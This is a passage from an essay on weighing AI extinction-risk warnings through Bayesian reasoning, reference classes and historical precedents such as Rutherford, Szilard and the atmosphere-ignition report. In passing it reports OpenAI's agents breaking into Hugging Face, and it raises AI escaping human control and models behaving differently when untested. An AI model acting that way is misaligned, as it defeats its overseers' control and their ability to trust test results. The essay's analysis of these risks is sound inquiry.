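| Speaker | Possible gain | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Company head who warns | Attention, investment, a reputation for responsibility | Does the company give up income or accept binding rules? |
| Company head or investor who dismisses the danger | Lighter regulation | Do private papers match the public statements? |
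| Employee who resigns and warns | Fame, a new career | What pay or shares did the person give up? |
| Academic or campaigner who warns | Grants, donations, book sales | Did the person hold this view before it paid? |
| Critic who calls the alarm a distraction | Attention and funds for work on other harms | Does the critic answer the arguments or only discuss motives? |

### Why motives do not settle the question

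German scientists showed in the 1930s that smoking causes lung cancer, and the Nazi government campaigned against cigarettes. After the war, other researchers partly ignored this work because of its source. They had good reason to distrust the Nazi government, but the finding was correct, and scientists took years to rediscover and confirm it. ExxonMobil's scientists also worked for an organisation with an obvious interest, but most of their forecasts of global warming proved accurate.

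The tobacco companies' papers proved that executives had deceived the public. The proof that smoking kills came instead from studies of smokers and from experiments such as the one on mice, and it would have been just as good if the companies had been honest.

When someone has a proven interest in a claim, his word is weaker evidence for it, because he would probably have said the same thing even if it were false. But his interest doesn't weaken a test that outsiders can repeat or an argument that readers can check. If an AI company announces that its new model is dangerously good at hacking, readers may suspect it is advertising, but the company's motive no longer matters much once independent testers get the same result.

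A person's motives matter most when nobody else can check their claims. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is largely a personal judgement, so readers have to decide how far to trust him. The same is true of an investor who says the chance is practically zero.

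## Work out how far a precedent should change a belief

Critics' dismissal of a warning may still be evidence, whether they are sincere or protecting their profits. Bayes' rule shows how much weight to give that evidence, and how far a record of failed warnings should count against a new one. The numbers introduced with "suppose" are invented to explain the method and are not estimates of the danger from AI.

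### How much a dismissal counts

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. To take account of new evidence, multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one warning in ten proves true, and that experts dismiss 60% of the true warnings and 90% of the false ones. Their dismissal of a warning then changes its probability as follows:

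1. The starting odds are 1 to 9.
2. The likelihood ratio of a dismissal is 60 ÷ 90, or two thirds.
3. The new odds are 1/9 × 2/3, or 2 to 27.
4. That is a probability of 2 ÷ 29, or about 6.9%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 warnings, the experts dismiss 60 of the 100 true ones and 810 of the 900 false ones, so 60 of the 870 dismissed warnings are true.

These experts are wrong about most of the true warnings, yet their opinion is worth having. A historian could fill a book with accurate accounts of the 60 true warnings they dismissed, and a dismissal would still be a reason for doubt. The Galileo gambit works only if the likelihood ratio is above one, which would require experts to dismiss true claims at a higher rate than false ones and so do worse than chance.

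When the same experts take a warning seriously, the probability changes much more. They take 40 true warnings and 90 false ones seriously, so a warning they take seriously has a 31% chance of being true. AI-risk warnings fit neither case, because AI researchers disagree so widely about the danger. Any argument that assumes "the experts" have dismissed or endorsed the warning therefore has a false premise.

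Now suppose that the people dismissing warnings would lose money if the public believed the warnings, and that they dismiss 95% of true warnings and 95% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is one, so the probability stays at 10%. The history of tobacco companies funding doubt is therefore a reason to ignore a company's denials, but not a reason to believe the opposite. A denial would be a sign of guilt, as people who compare AI companies with tobacco companies sometimes treat it, if companies dismissed true warnings more often than false ones. They might, since a true warning is probably a greater threat to their profits. If they dismiss 95% of true warnings and 80% of false ones, though, their denial raises the probability only from 10% to about 12%.

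Several dismissals count as separate evidence only if the people reached their views independently. Ten independent experts of the kind described above would together reduce the 10% to about 0.2%. If nine of them were repeating the tenth, the 10% should fall only to 6.9%.

### How much a bad record counts

Doubters usually start from the record of failed warnings. Suppose only 1 warning in 50 proves true, which gives starting odds of 1 to 49. That is a good reason to doubt a warning if we know nothing else about it. Now suppose researchers find direct evidence that is 20 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false. The new odds are 20 to 49, or a probability of about 29%.

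The doubter was right to start at 2% but should now raise that estimate. The person who gave the warning would be wrong to call the evidence proof, because the warning is still more likely to be false than true. Reaching even odds from 2% would take a likelihood ratio of 49.

The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate. Unlike Galileo's trial, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is direct evidence about AI. If AI systems are on course to escape human control, such an incident was quite likely. But the Bloomberg editorial blamed recent incidents on flaws in oversight and engineering, and those flaws could cause break-ins even if AI never threatens humanity. Suppose the incident had a 90% chance of happening in the first case and a 45% chance in the second. The likelihood ratio is then two, and someone who gave the first case a 10% chance should raise that to about 18%. Someone who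 thinks careless testing made a break-in almost certain in either case should hardly change their estimate. These two people disagree about how well OpenAI secured its tests, which investigators can examine.

### Two starting points for AI

The base rate is only a starting point, and it depends on which past cases you count. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that an event can belong to many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result". An AI-risk warning is about a new technology, comes from scientists and predicts human extinction, and past warnings of each kind have proved right at different rates.

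The paper argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities to make predictions, so an event need not have one true probability. But an official who has to choose a number still needs a way to choose it. The usual test is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, but nobody can test forecasts of human extinction this way.

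In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within 50 years. The table shows two of them, and its last column applies the invented likelihood ratio of 20 to his averages.

| Reference class | What he counted | Average chance of extinction | After evidence with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
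| Threats that people say could end humanity | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar threats | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out after humans or other invaders arrived | 6.7% | 59% |

Two people could therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether extinction is a remote possibility or more likely than not. Each class is defensible. The first, other dangers that people have argued could end humanity, seems a fair comparison because the case for extinction by AI also rests mainly on argument. But an asteroid, unlike an AI, does not plan or respond to what people do. The second class fits the theory behind many warnings, which is about what a more intelligent being does to less intelligent ones. But people design AI systems and can test some before releasing the rest, which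 mammoths could not do with humans.

Averages within a class are also uncertain. With a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few high values, the 6.7% falls to about 0.5%. Freitas-Groff also considered past inventions that had seemed threatening. His formula starts with an assumed rate of extinction from such inventions and lowers it for each one that did not cause extinction, giving 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) after *n* inventions. The same history gives about 6% if we sort the inventions into seven broad categories and about 0.6% if we count eighty separate ones.

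Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other with a new class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That seems right. But he calls his work rough, and his results range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, which is too wide to settle a disagreement between 1% and 10%.

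Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all such classes in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that an insurer can predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI is unlike any other event, and the fate of other species does not show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds no historical precedents or even close analogies from which to calculate the risk.

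Forecasters' track records don't solve the problem either. In a tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the skilled general forecasters put it very close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why past scores cannot show who is right. A forecaster who knew the true chance of every event but never gave a figure below 1% would exaggerate every remote danger, yet would score almost the same as one who always gave the true chance. It would take something like a hundred million forecasts to detect the difference.

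### Hindsight selection and a language model in 1633

Base rates are even harder to judge from memory because of hindsight selection, the habit of remembering dismissed claims that proved true and forgetting those that experts rightly dismissed. Suppose that experts dismissed 1,000 claims, of which 50 were true. Later writers tell the stories of 40 of the true claims and only 20 of the 950 false ones. Someone who reads all 60 stories will conclude that two-thirds of dismissed claims are true, when the real figure is 5%. People who collect stories of failed panics can make the opposite mistake, because a ridiculous scare makes a better story than a warning that led someone to repair a boiler.

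To avoid hindsight selection, we have to imagine judging the claims before anyone knew the outcome. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) imagine a large language model in 1633, trained on everything people had published by then. They argue that it would call Galileo's claim that the Earth moves delusional, because most of its texts came from the tradition of Aristotle and Ptolemy. It would be more likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, who believed that the stars and planets affected human lives. How often people repeated each idea would not show which one later generations would accept.

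Felin and Holweg use the story to argue that language models can only restate what people have written and cannot produce new knowledge. Their argument was about the systems of 2024, and they allowed that future systems might reason as people do.

Felin and Holweg's example also assumes that a better reasoner would have sided with Galileo. They set him against Ptolemy and mention Tycho only as an astrologer, leaving out his system, which was then the serious rival to Copernicus's. According to a commentary on the Vatican Observatory's website, the verdict they imagine the model giving sounds like "foolish and absurd in philosophy", the verdict on Copernicus in 1616. The commentary draws the lesson from Felin and Holweg that people can discern new truths and AI systems can't, but the consultants who gave the 1616 verdict were people.

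The thought experiment works better as a lesson about precedents. In 1633 the authorities rejected worthless ideas as well as the idea that the Earth moves, so nobody could tell from their rejection alone which kind of idea it was. Evidence about the ideas themselves was more useful. In 1631 Pierre Gassendi, in Paris, had watched Mercury cross the face of the Sun on the day Johannes Kepler had predicted. Kepler's success didn't prove that the Earth moves, but astrologers could not match it.

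Kauk's survey of 241 language models is a real test of a similar kind. The models' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster was 10%, and letting them reason for longer barely changed their estimates. If the models are mostly repeating what people have written, their agreement should count as one opinion rather than 241.

### When an analogy carries weight

A single precedent is sometimes stronger evidence than a whole class of cases, because we understand why it turned out as it did. Counting resemblances is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as" between lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody would infer that lines of the same length do too.

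The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions in 1966 for a good analogy in science:

- The two cases share features that people can observe.
- In the known case, there is a causal connection between those features and the outcome.
- The new case does not lack anything essential to that connection.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, put the requirement more generally in 2010. The shared features must clearly have produced the outcome in the known case, and no important difference should stop them from producing it in the new one.

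Galileo used an analogy that meets this standard. Through his telescope he saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. On Earth, the morning sun lights mountain tops before valleys, so he inferred that the Moon has mountains and estimated their height. The analogy works because sunlight casts shadows in the same way on the Moon and the Earth, despite their many differences.

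Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crackling noise. Since metal points attract electricity, he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. He wrote "Let the experiment be made", which is good advice when an analogy is suggestive and a test is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many analogies aim only to show that an idea deserves investigation. A precedent could likewise justify research into AI risk without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

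### Lists of likenesses and differences

Historians have developed a simpler method for people who have to decide quickly. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May of Harvard recommended making lists before arguing from the past. Harvard Business Review's *Harvard Business Essentials, Decision Making* (2005) summarises the method. Decision-makers first separate what they know from what is uncertain and what they are assuming. Then they list how the present case resembles earlier ones and how it differs.

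Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, reports May's rule that anyone who can't name at least three similarities and three differences between two cases should discuss the comparison further. He also describes "Alexander's question" of what new evidence would change a presumption. Neustadt and May named it after Russell Alexander, an adviser on the 1976 swine flu programme, whose colleagues never agreed on what evidence should make them stop.

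Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to Donato, President Kennedy and his advisers examined each analogy before relying on it. They dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade but kept the one with Pearl Harbor, which persuaded Kennedy not to order a sudden air attack on Cuba. The Pearl Harbor comparison was a moral one about what kind of act a surprise attack would be, so it needed no base rate. The story is weaker evidence for the method, because Neustadt and May chose a crisis that ended well and we don't know how often careful lists have preceded disasters.

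Three likenesses are also too low a standard if none of them affected the outcome. A column for what each feature helped to produce brings in Hesse's and Bartha's condition. The comparison with leaded petrol then looks like this:

| Leaded petrol, 1925 | AI now | What the feature helped to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Lead was a known poison | Nobody has shown that a more capable system would act against people | The harm |
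| Exhaust fumes reached people who had not chosen the product | An escaped system could do the same | The harm |
| Poisoning built up slowly and out of sight | Possible for some harms, but not for a sudden loss of control | The delay |
| The industry paid for the research for 40 years | Companies do much of the testing, but outsiders test too | The delay |
| The product was profitable and had powerful backers | The same | The delay |

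Most of the clear similarities are in the rows about delay, so the precedent supports the prediction that governments would respond slowly to a sound warning about AI. It gives little reason to think the warning is sound. Lead caused harm because it is poisonous, and the dispute is about whether AI has a comparable property.

The same test applies to precedents that doubters cite. Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast failed largely because farmers were already planting better wheat and rice. His failure would be good evidence against AI-risk warnings if reliable methods of controlling advanced AI were spreading in the same way. But a doubter who could point to such methods would have a strong argument without citing Ehrlich.

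### What one failed panic could prove

A common argument, nicknamed the "coffeepocalypse", is that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. The argument's likelihood ratio depends on how probable it is that a doubter could find one old scare that proved unfounded. That probability is practically 100% whether or not AI is dangerous, so the ratio is one and the example should change nobody's mind.

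A single unjustified scare would count for slightly more if someone had drawn it at random from a complete list of scares. Suppose we already knew of 100 scares, of which 20 were justified. Adding one more unjustified scare would reduce the justified share from 20% to 19.8%. People who cite a single missed warning, such as the one about leaded petrol, gain just as little.

A speaker who cites one needless scare usually wants to remind listeners of all the others they have heard about. One example can refute the claim that every scare proves justified, but hardly anyone makes that claim. The argument therefore depends on whether needless scares are more common than neglected dangers. Hansen and Tickner's counts can't be used to settle this because of how the cases were selected.

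Coffee also fails the test for a good analogy. It is safe for most people because of what moderate amounts of caffeine do in the body, and AI has no such feature. The old fear was not entirely foolish either, since a king had some reason to worry about coffee houses even if the coffee was harmless. Charles II of England tried to close them in 1675 because he thought people were spreading sedition there. In July 1789, two days before the fall of the Bastille, Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside a café.

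### When a low probability is enough

A precaution can be worth taking even if the harm is improbable. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes and *C* the cost of the precaution. On average, the precaution is worth taking if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, so *p* must be greater than *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

If a disaster would cost 1,000 units and a precaution halves the risk, a precaution that costs 2 units is worth taking at any probability above 0.4%. If it costs 100 units, the threshold is 20%. The swine flu programme, for example, cost $135 million against a possible loss of about $3.9 billion. For a harmless vaccine that prevented the whole loss, the threshold would have been about 3.5%. For one that prevented half of it, the threshold would have been about 7%, and the injuries that the real vaccine caused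 would have raised it further.

One objection is that a speaker can lower the threshold by predicting a bigger disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs whatever we give up by believing. Some people count every possible future life as part of the loss from extinction. If that makes the loss infinite, any probability of extinction above zero justifies any sacrifice to prevent it.

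The problem remains with ordinary numbers. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people means 800,000 deaths on average, so even Freitas-Groff's lowest figure could justify expensive precautions. He argues that AI differs from a far-fetched threat because several of his reference classes give much higher probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that none of these figures has a sound basis and that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

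Two restrictions make the rule harder to abuse. First, the probability has to come from evidence other than the claim itself. If a stranger threatens to destroy a city unless you give him ten dollars, and then threatens to destroy the world, the second threat is larger but less believable. Second, the rule has to count disasters that the precaution might cause, including remote ones. A halt to AI development could delay a medical treatment or let a less careful developer take the lead.

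Under these restrictions, the size of the predicted disaster isn't enough to admit AI-risk warnings, but they aren't excluded either, because there is some evidence for parts of them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader made two fair objections: if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting development would increase the risk, and a policy should also work well if the risk is high.

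A person who can't estimate the probability can still work out the threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly examines what chance of catastrophe a well-meaning planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. A sceptic who puts the danger at 1% and a researcher who puts it at 25% should both take the invented precaution with a threshold of 0.4%, but they would disagree about the one with a threshold of 20%.

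## A full test of one comparison: Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

Writers who warn of AI risk often prefer a precedent from nuclear physics to Galileo. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the hope of atomic power "moonshine". By most accounts Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This dispute was about whether people could build something that later proved very dangerous, so it resembles the dispute over AI more than Galileo's dispute with the Church does.

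### How Russell and Yudkowsky use the story

The best-known version comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), says that releasing nuclear energy "went from impossible to essentially solved in less than twenty-four hours". He concludes that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity when our future is at stake. He sees "a kind of denialism" in AI researchers who answer warnings by saying that their field will never reach its goals. He likens them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. His argument is roughly this:

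1. Rutherford knew as much about atomic nuclei as anyone, and he thought nobody could get useful power from them.
2. Szilard thought of a way within a day.
3. *AI researchers who say that superhuman AI is impossible or remote are no better placed to know than Rutherford was.*
4. So people should prepare for superhuman AI now.

The conclusion also depends on superhuman AI being dangerous, which Russell argues separately. He thinks people can't specify their objectives completely, and that a very capable machine pursuing the wrong objective would stop anyone from switching it off. The events of 1933 aren't evidence for or against that argument.

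The sceptics Russell answers make different claims. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he quotes a report by a group of AI researchers that "no race of superhuman robots" is on the horizon "or probably even possible". Rutherford's mistake is a fair warning to them, although "probably" makes their claim weaker than his. Russell also answers Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who was making a point about timing when he compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. That is a good answer, and it doesn't depend on Rutherford's mistake.

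Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) is more interested in when the technology will arrive. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that big developments often seem decades away even to the people who are about to achieve them. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he supervised the first one. Yudkowsky suggests that Rutherford was in a similar position, because splitting atoms one at a time was so laborious that getting useful energy from them seemed absurd.

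On this view, experts say "fifty years" whether a technology is fifty years away or two. If so, the likelihood ratio of that statement is close to one, and hearing it should hardly change anyone's estimate. This would remove a reason to believe that AI is far off, but it wouldn't provide a reason to think it is near.

Fermi is a better example of an expert who took a fairly unlikely danger seriously than of one who thought it impossible. According to Szilard's recollections, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. One event cannot show that Fermi's 10% forecast was wrong, and he went on to work on the problem.

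Yudkowsky also describes a conference where several eminent researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One doubted that any system would reach 80% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A few months later a new method reached about 70%, so the forecast still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but by a smaller margin. The silence is only an anecdote, but it is better evidence about AI researchers' forecasts than any physicist's statement from 1933.

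### Why Rutherford's remark was reasonable

Rutherford spoke at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the next day's report in The Times. Rutherford said that these processes might release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way".

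He was discussing reactions that his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had produced at Cambridge the year before, when they fired protons at lithium. A proton that enters a lithium nucleus splits it into two helium nuclei and releases about 17 million electronvolts (an electronvolt is a very small unit of energy). But protons and nuclei both have a positive charge, so they repel each other, and nearly all the protons lose their energy without splitting anything. Suppose each proton carries half a million electronvolts and one in 100 million succeeds, which is roughly the right order of magnitude:

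1. The 100 million protons carry 50 trillion electronvolts between them.
2. The one successful proton releases 17 million.
3. The experimenter therefore puts in about three million times as much energy as the reaction gives back.

The blog compares this to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine. Rutherford was right about proton beams, and nobody has since built a power station that fires protons at lithium.

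Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on how broadly he meant the remark. The Times reported that he dismissed anyone who looked for power in the transformation of "the atoms". Europhysics News (2011) has "these atoms", which could mean only the ones in the experiments. The journal *Nature* reported a warning about "atomic transmutations" in general. He was right if he meant only the atoms in the experiments, but if he meant all atoms, he went beyond his evidence, because his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in 1932, and nuclei do not repel neutrons, which have no charge.

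### What Szilard had and what he lacked

Szilard read the report in The Times at his London hotel and went for a walk. His idea was to let the reaction supply its own neutrons:

1. A neutron enters a nucleus and splits it, which releases energy.
2. The nucleus also releases two or more new neutrons.
3. Each of these can split another nucleus, and so on.

Let *k* be the average number of neutrons from each splitting that go on to split another nucleus. After *n* rounds, one neutron has become *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 2, about 80 rounds will split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. If *k* is 0.9, a million neutrons fall to fewer than 30 after 100 rounds. A small change that raises *k* above one therefore turns a reaction that dies out into one that can drive a reactor or a bomb, which is why the prospects for nuclear energy could change so suddenly.

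Szilard did not know of any element that would behave like this. He thought of beryllium, which does not work, and later hoped for indium. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. By December 1938 his experiments had failed, and he wrote to tell the Admiralty that it need not keep the patent.

That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission. Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford dismissed energy from "atomic fission", but nobody knew of fission in 1933, and Rutherford died in 1937.

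Russell's "essentially solved" is therefore too strong. Szilard had solved the problem in principle, assuming that a suitable element existed. It took more than five years to find the reaction, more than nine to build the first reactor and more than eighteen to generate electricity from one, in December 1951. A prediction in September 1933 that atomic power was at least five years away would therefore have been right. The twenty-four-hour figure also depends on Szilard's memory and a historian's reconstruction, and a reader commenting on the blog dates the idea only to late 1933.

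The slower version of the story still supports a warning that we can't infer how long we have from the fact that a breakthrough is still needed. In October 2026 about half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said that human-level AI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. It may well need one, just as atomic energy did in 1933. But Szilard was giving up on the chain reaction in the same month that two chemists in Berlin found what he needed.

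### Did Rutherford mean what he said?

The historian of science John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford knew neutrons might one day release nuclear energy and played this down on purpose. *Advent calendar #23* quotes Jenkin as saying that Rutherford followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a new war with a devastating new weapon.

Some evidence supports this. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford feared that people would release the energy of the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. He also reportedly told Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, to keep an eye on the subject. The fear was common long before 1933. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* mentions H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel from the time of the First World War that described a nuclear war, and a later play on a similar theme.

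But Rutherford had doubted atomic power in public for years. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, describes him as doubtful that people could harness the atom to do their work. That was nine years before the neutron's discovery, when he had good scientific reasons for doubt and little need to hide a weapon. The simplest explanation is that he sincerely thought the known methods hopeless and also feared what a better one might do. Jenkin may be right that fear made him more emphatic.

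If Jenkin is right, Rutherford said less than he believed because he wanted to prevent the danger, and the story is no longer an example of a great expert failing to see what was coming. His motive was also very different from a tobacco company's, since he had no product to protect. Anyone who cites Rutherford as an expert who got it wrong should mention this possibility.

### The attempt at secrecy in 1939

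When Szilard heard about fission, he wanted to find out whether it released enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and to keep the answer from Germany. In February 1939 he wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, suggesting that physicists might hold back such results. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University in New York, and he later recalled thinking that night that the world was "headed for grief". Fermi, who was measuring the same thing nearby, disliked secrecy but agreed to delay publication.

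Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had also found the neutrons and published in March. In April the group declined to join the agreement, partly because its members doubted that everyone else would keep to it, and published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Szilard and Fermi then published their own results. Within weeks, governments in several countries, including Germany, took an interest. American physicists arranged more effective secrecy in 1940, after the war had begun.

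In 1939, competing physicists tried to keep their results secret. One group refused, and the agreement collapsed within about two months, even though only a few laboratories were involved and most of the physicists knew one another. Yudkowsky hopes that the project closest to human-level AI will not publish its theories in advance. The episode is some evidence that this would be hard to arrange without war or government pressure. It does not show whether secrecy would be wise, since secrecy would also keep outsiders from checking whether the project was safe.

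### The fear of setting fire to the air

Nuclear physics also provides a precedent that suits sceptics. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American bomb, suggested that the bomb's heat might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the original worry was that hydrogen nuclei in air and water might fuse into helium and release enough energy to sustain the reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who directed part of the project, as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance.

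The physicists dealt with this fear by calculation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the result in a report numbered LA-602. They concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and which they considered its most dangerous ingredient:

1. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses.
2. To estimate the gain, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch and that each reaction yields 17.7 million electronvolts. Both assumptions exaggerated the danger on purpose.
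3. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei in very hot air. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes.
4. The losses turned out to exceed the gains at every temperature.

Hot air radiates energy away faster than fusing nitrogen can replace it. On the exaggerated assumptions, losses were only about 1.6 times gains at the worst point, a temperature of over 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, which would require completely splitting about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, an effect that Compton himself had discovered.

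Sources disagree about when the physicists wrote this down. Hackaday says that Konopinski and Teller reported six months before the first nuclear test in July 1945, whereas Inside Science dates the report to 1946. LA-602 has the later date, so anyone who felt reassured at the test must have relied on earlier work. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, recalled in 1991 that Konopinski had written "one or two very good papers" that settled the matter, according to a transcript quoted on Physics Forums by undefined314.

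The report is more cautious than Bethe remembered. Its last paragraph calls unlimited spread very unlikely but says that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments make further work "highly desirable". This caution was sensible, because physicists can make large mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. The people who calculated the risk to the atmosphere had allowed for mistakes of this kind by overstating the danger wherever they were unsure.

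### Is there a similar calculation for AI?

So far there is no such calculation for AI. Konopinski and his colleagues could do theirs because they knew which reactions to fear, could put an upper limit on the energy each would release, and understood how hot gas loses energy. Nobody has a theory that predicts how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, or that sets an upper limit on what a system of a given size can do. Companies test their models, but a test shows only what a model did on that occasion, and a model, unlike nitrogen, might behave differently when it is not being tested.

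The closest parallel to Szilard's *k* is probably in AI systems that help develop better AI systems. Progress would speed up by itself if each round of improvement made the next one larger, and die away if it made the next one smaller. Researchers have only rough estimates of which would happen. With a good estimate, we would know how fast AI might improve, but not whether people could control it.

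Russell complains that sceptics "have failed to explain why superintelligent AI systems will necessarily remain under human control". This amounts to asking them for an AI version of LA-602, the report in which Konopinski and his colleagues gave good reasons to think the risk of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was negligible. The request is fair to sceptics who call the AI risk negligible. It is less fair to those who say only that the case for catastrophe is unproven, because those who warn of catastrophe have not produced a calculation either. Physicists in 1939 could show that a chain reaction was likely by counting neutrons, but those who warn about AI have no similar way to show that control must fail.

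For the same reason, a sceptic can't dismiss AI-risk warnings by pointing out that the atmosphere did not catch fire. The physicists were entitled to go ahead because they had examined the fear and found a specific reason why it was mistaken. Teller raised the alarm and then helped to check it, so the episode better supports investigating warnings than ignoring them.

### Likenesses and differences

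| Nuclear energy in the 1930s | AI now | What the feature bears on |
|---|---|---|
| The leading expert dismissed the prospect in public | Some AI researchers call superhuman AI impossible or remote, while others expect it soon | Whether to trust a dismissal |
| Physicists knew that nuclei hold enormous energy | The human brain shows that matter can be intelligent | Whether it can be done |
| One reaction was missing, and chemists found it by surprise | Researchers disagree about what is missing, if anything | How soon it will happen |
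| A fast chain reaction would obviously explode | Researchers disagree about whether a very capable system would act against people | Whether it is dangerous |
| People built the bomb on purpose and decided when to drop it | The main warning is about systems that act against their makers' wishes | What kind of danger it is |

The first two rows match closely, and they concern whether the technology is possible. The brain is perhaps even better evidence of this than the energy in nuclei was, because it is a working example, though only of human-level intelligence. In the other rows, the two cases differ on the points that matter most for a forecast of extinction. The bomb killed people because it worked as its makers intended, which makes it a closer precedent for the misuse of AI than for loss of control.

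Russell has another nuclear comparison that fits better. When Oren Etzioni, who then ran an AI research institute, accused people who warn about AI of Luddism, Russell replied that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for insisting on controlling the fission reaction. He adds that accidents greatly slowed the industry's growth. From 1991 to 2010 it added only about a tenth as much net capacity a year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The comparison concerns how engineers should treat a hazard. It shows that people can warn of a danger without opposing the technology, but not that the hazard of AI is as real as that of a reactor.

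Rutherford is also an example chosen with hindsight, since people remember his remark because atomic power later proved it wrong. Optimistic predictions have failed too, as Russell shows a few pages before he tells the Rutherford story. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI officially began, expected to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Enthusiasm for AI then collapsed twice, in the late 1960s and again after a boom in the 1980s. Experts have misjudged AI in both directions, so their record is a reason to be very uncertain about when advances will come.

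### The defenders' reply

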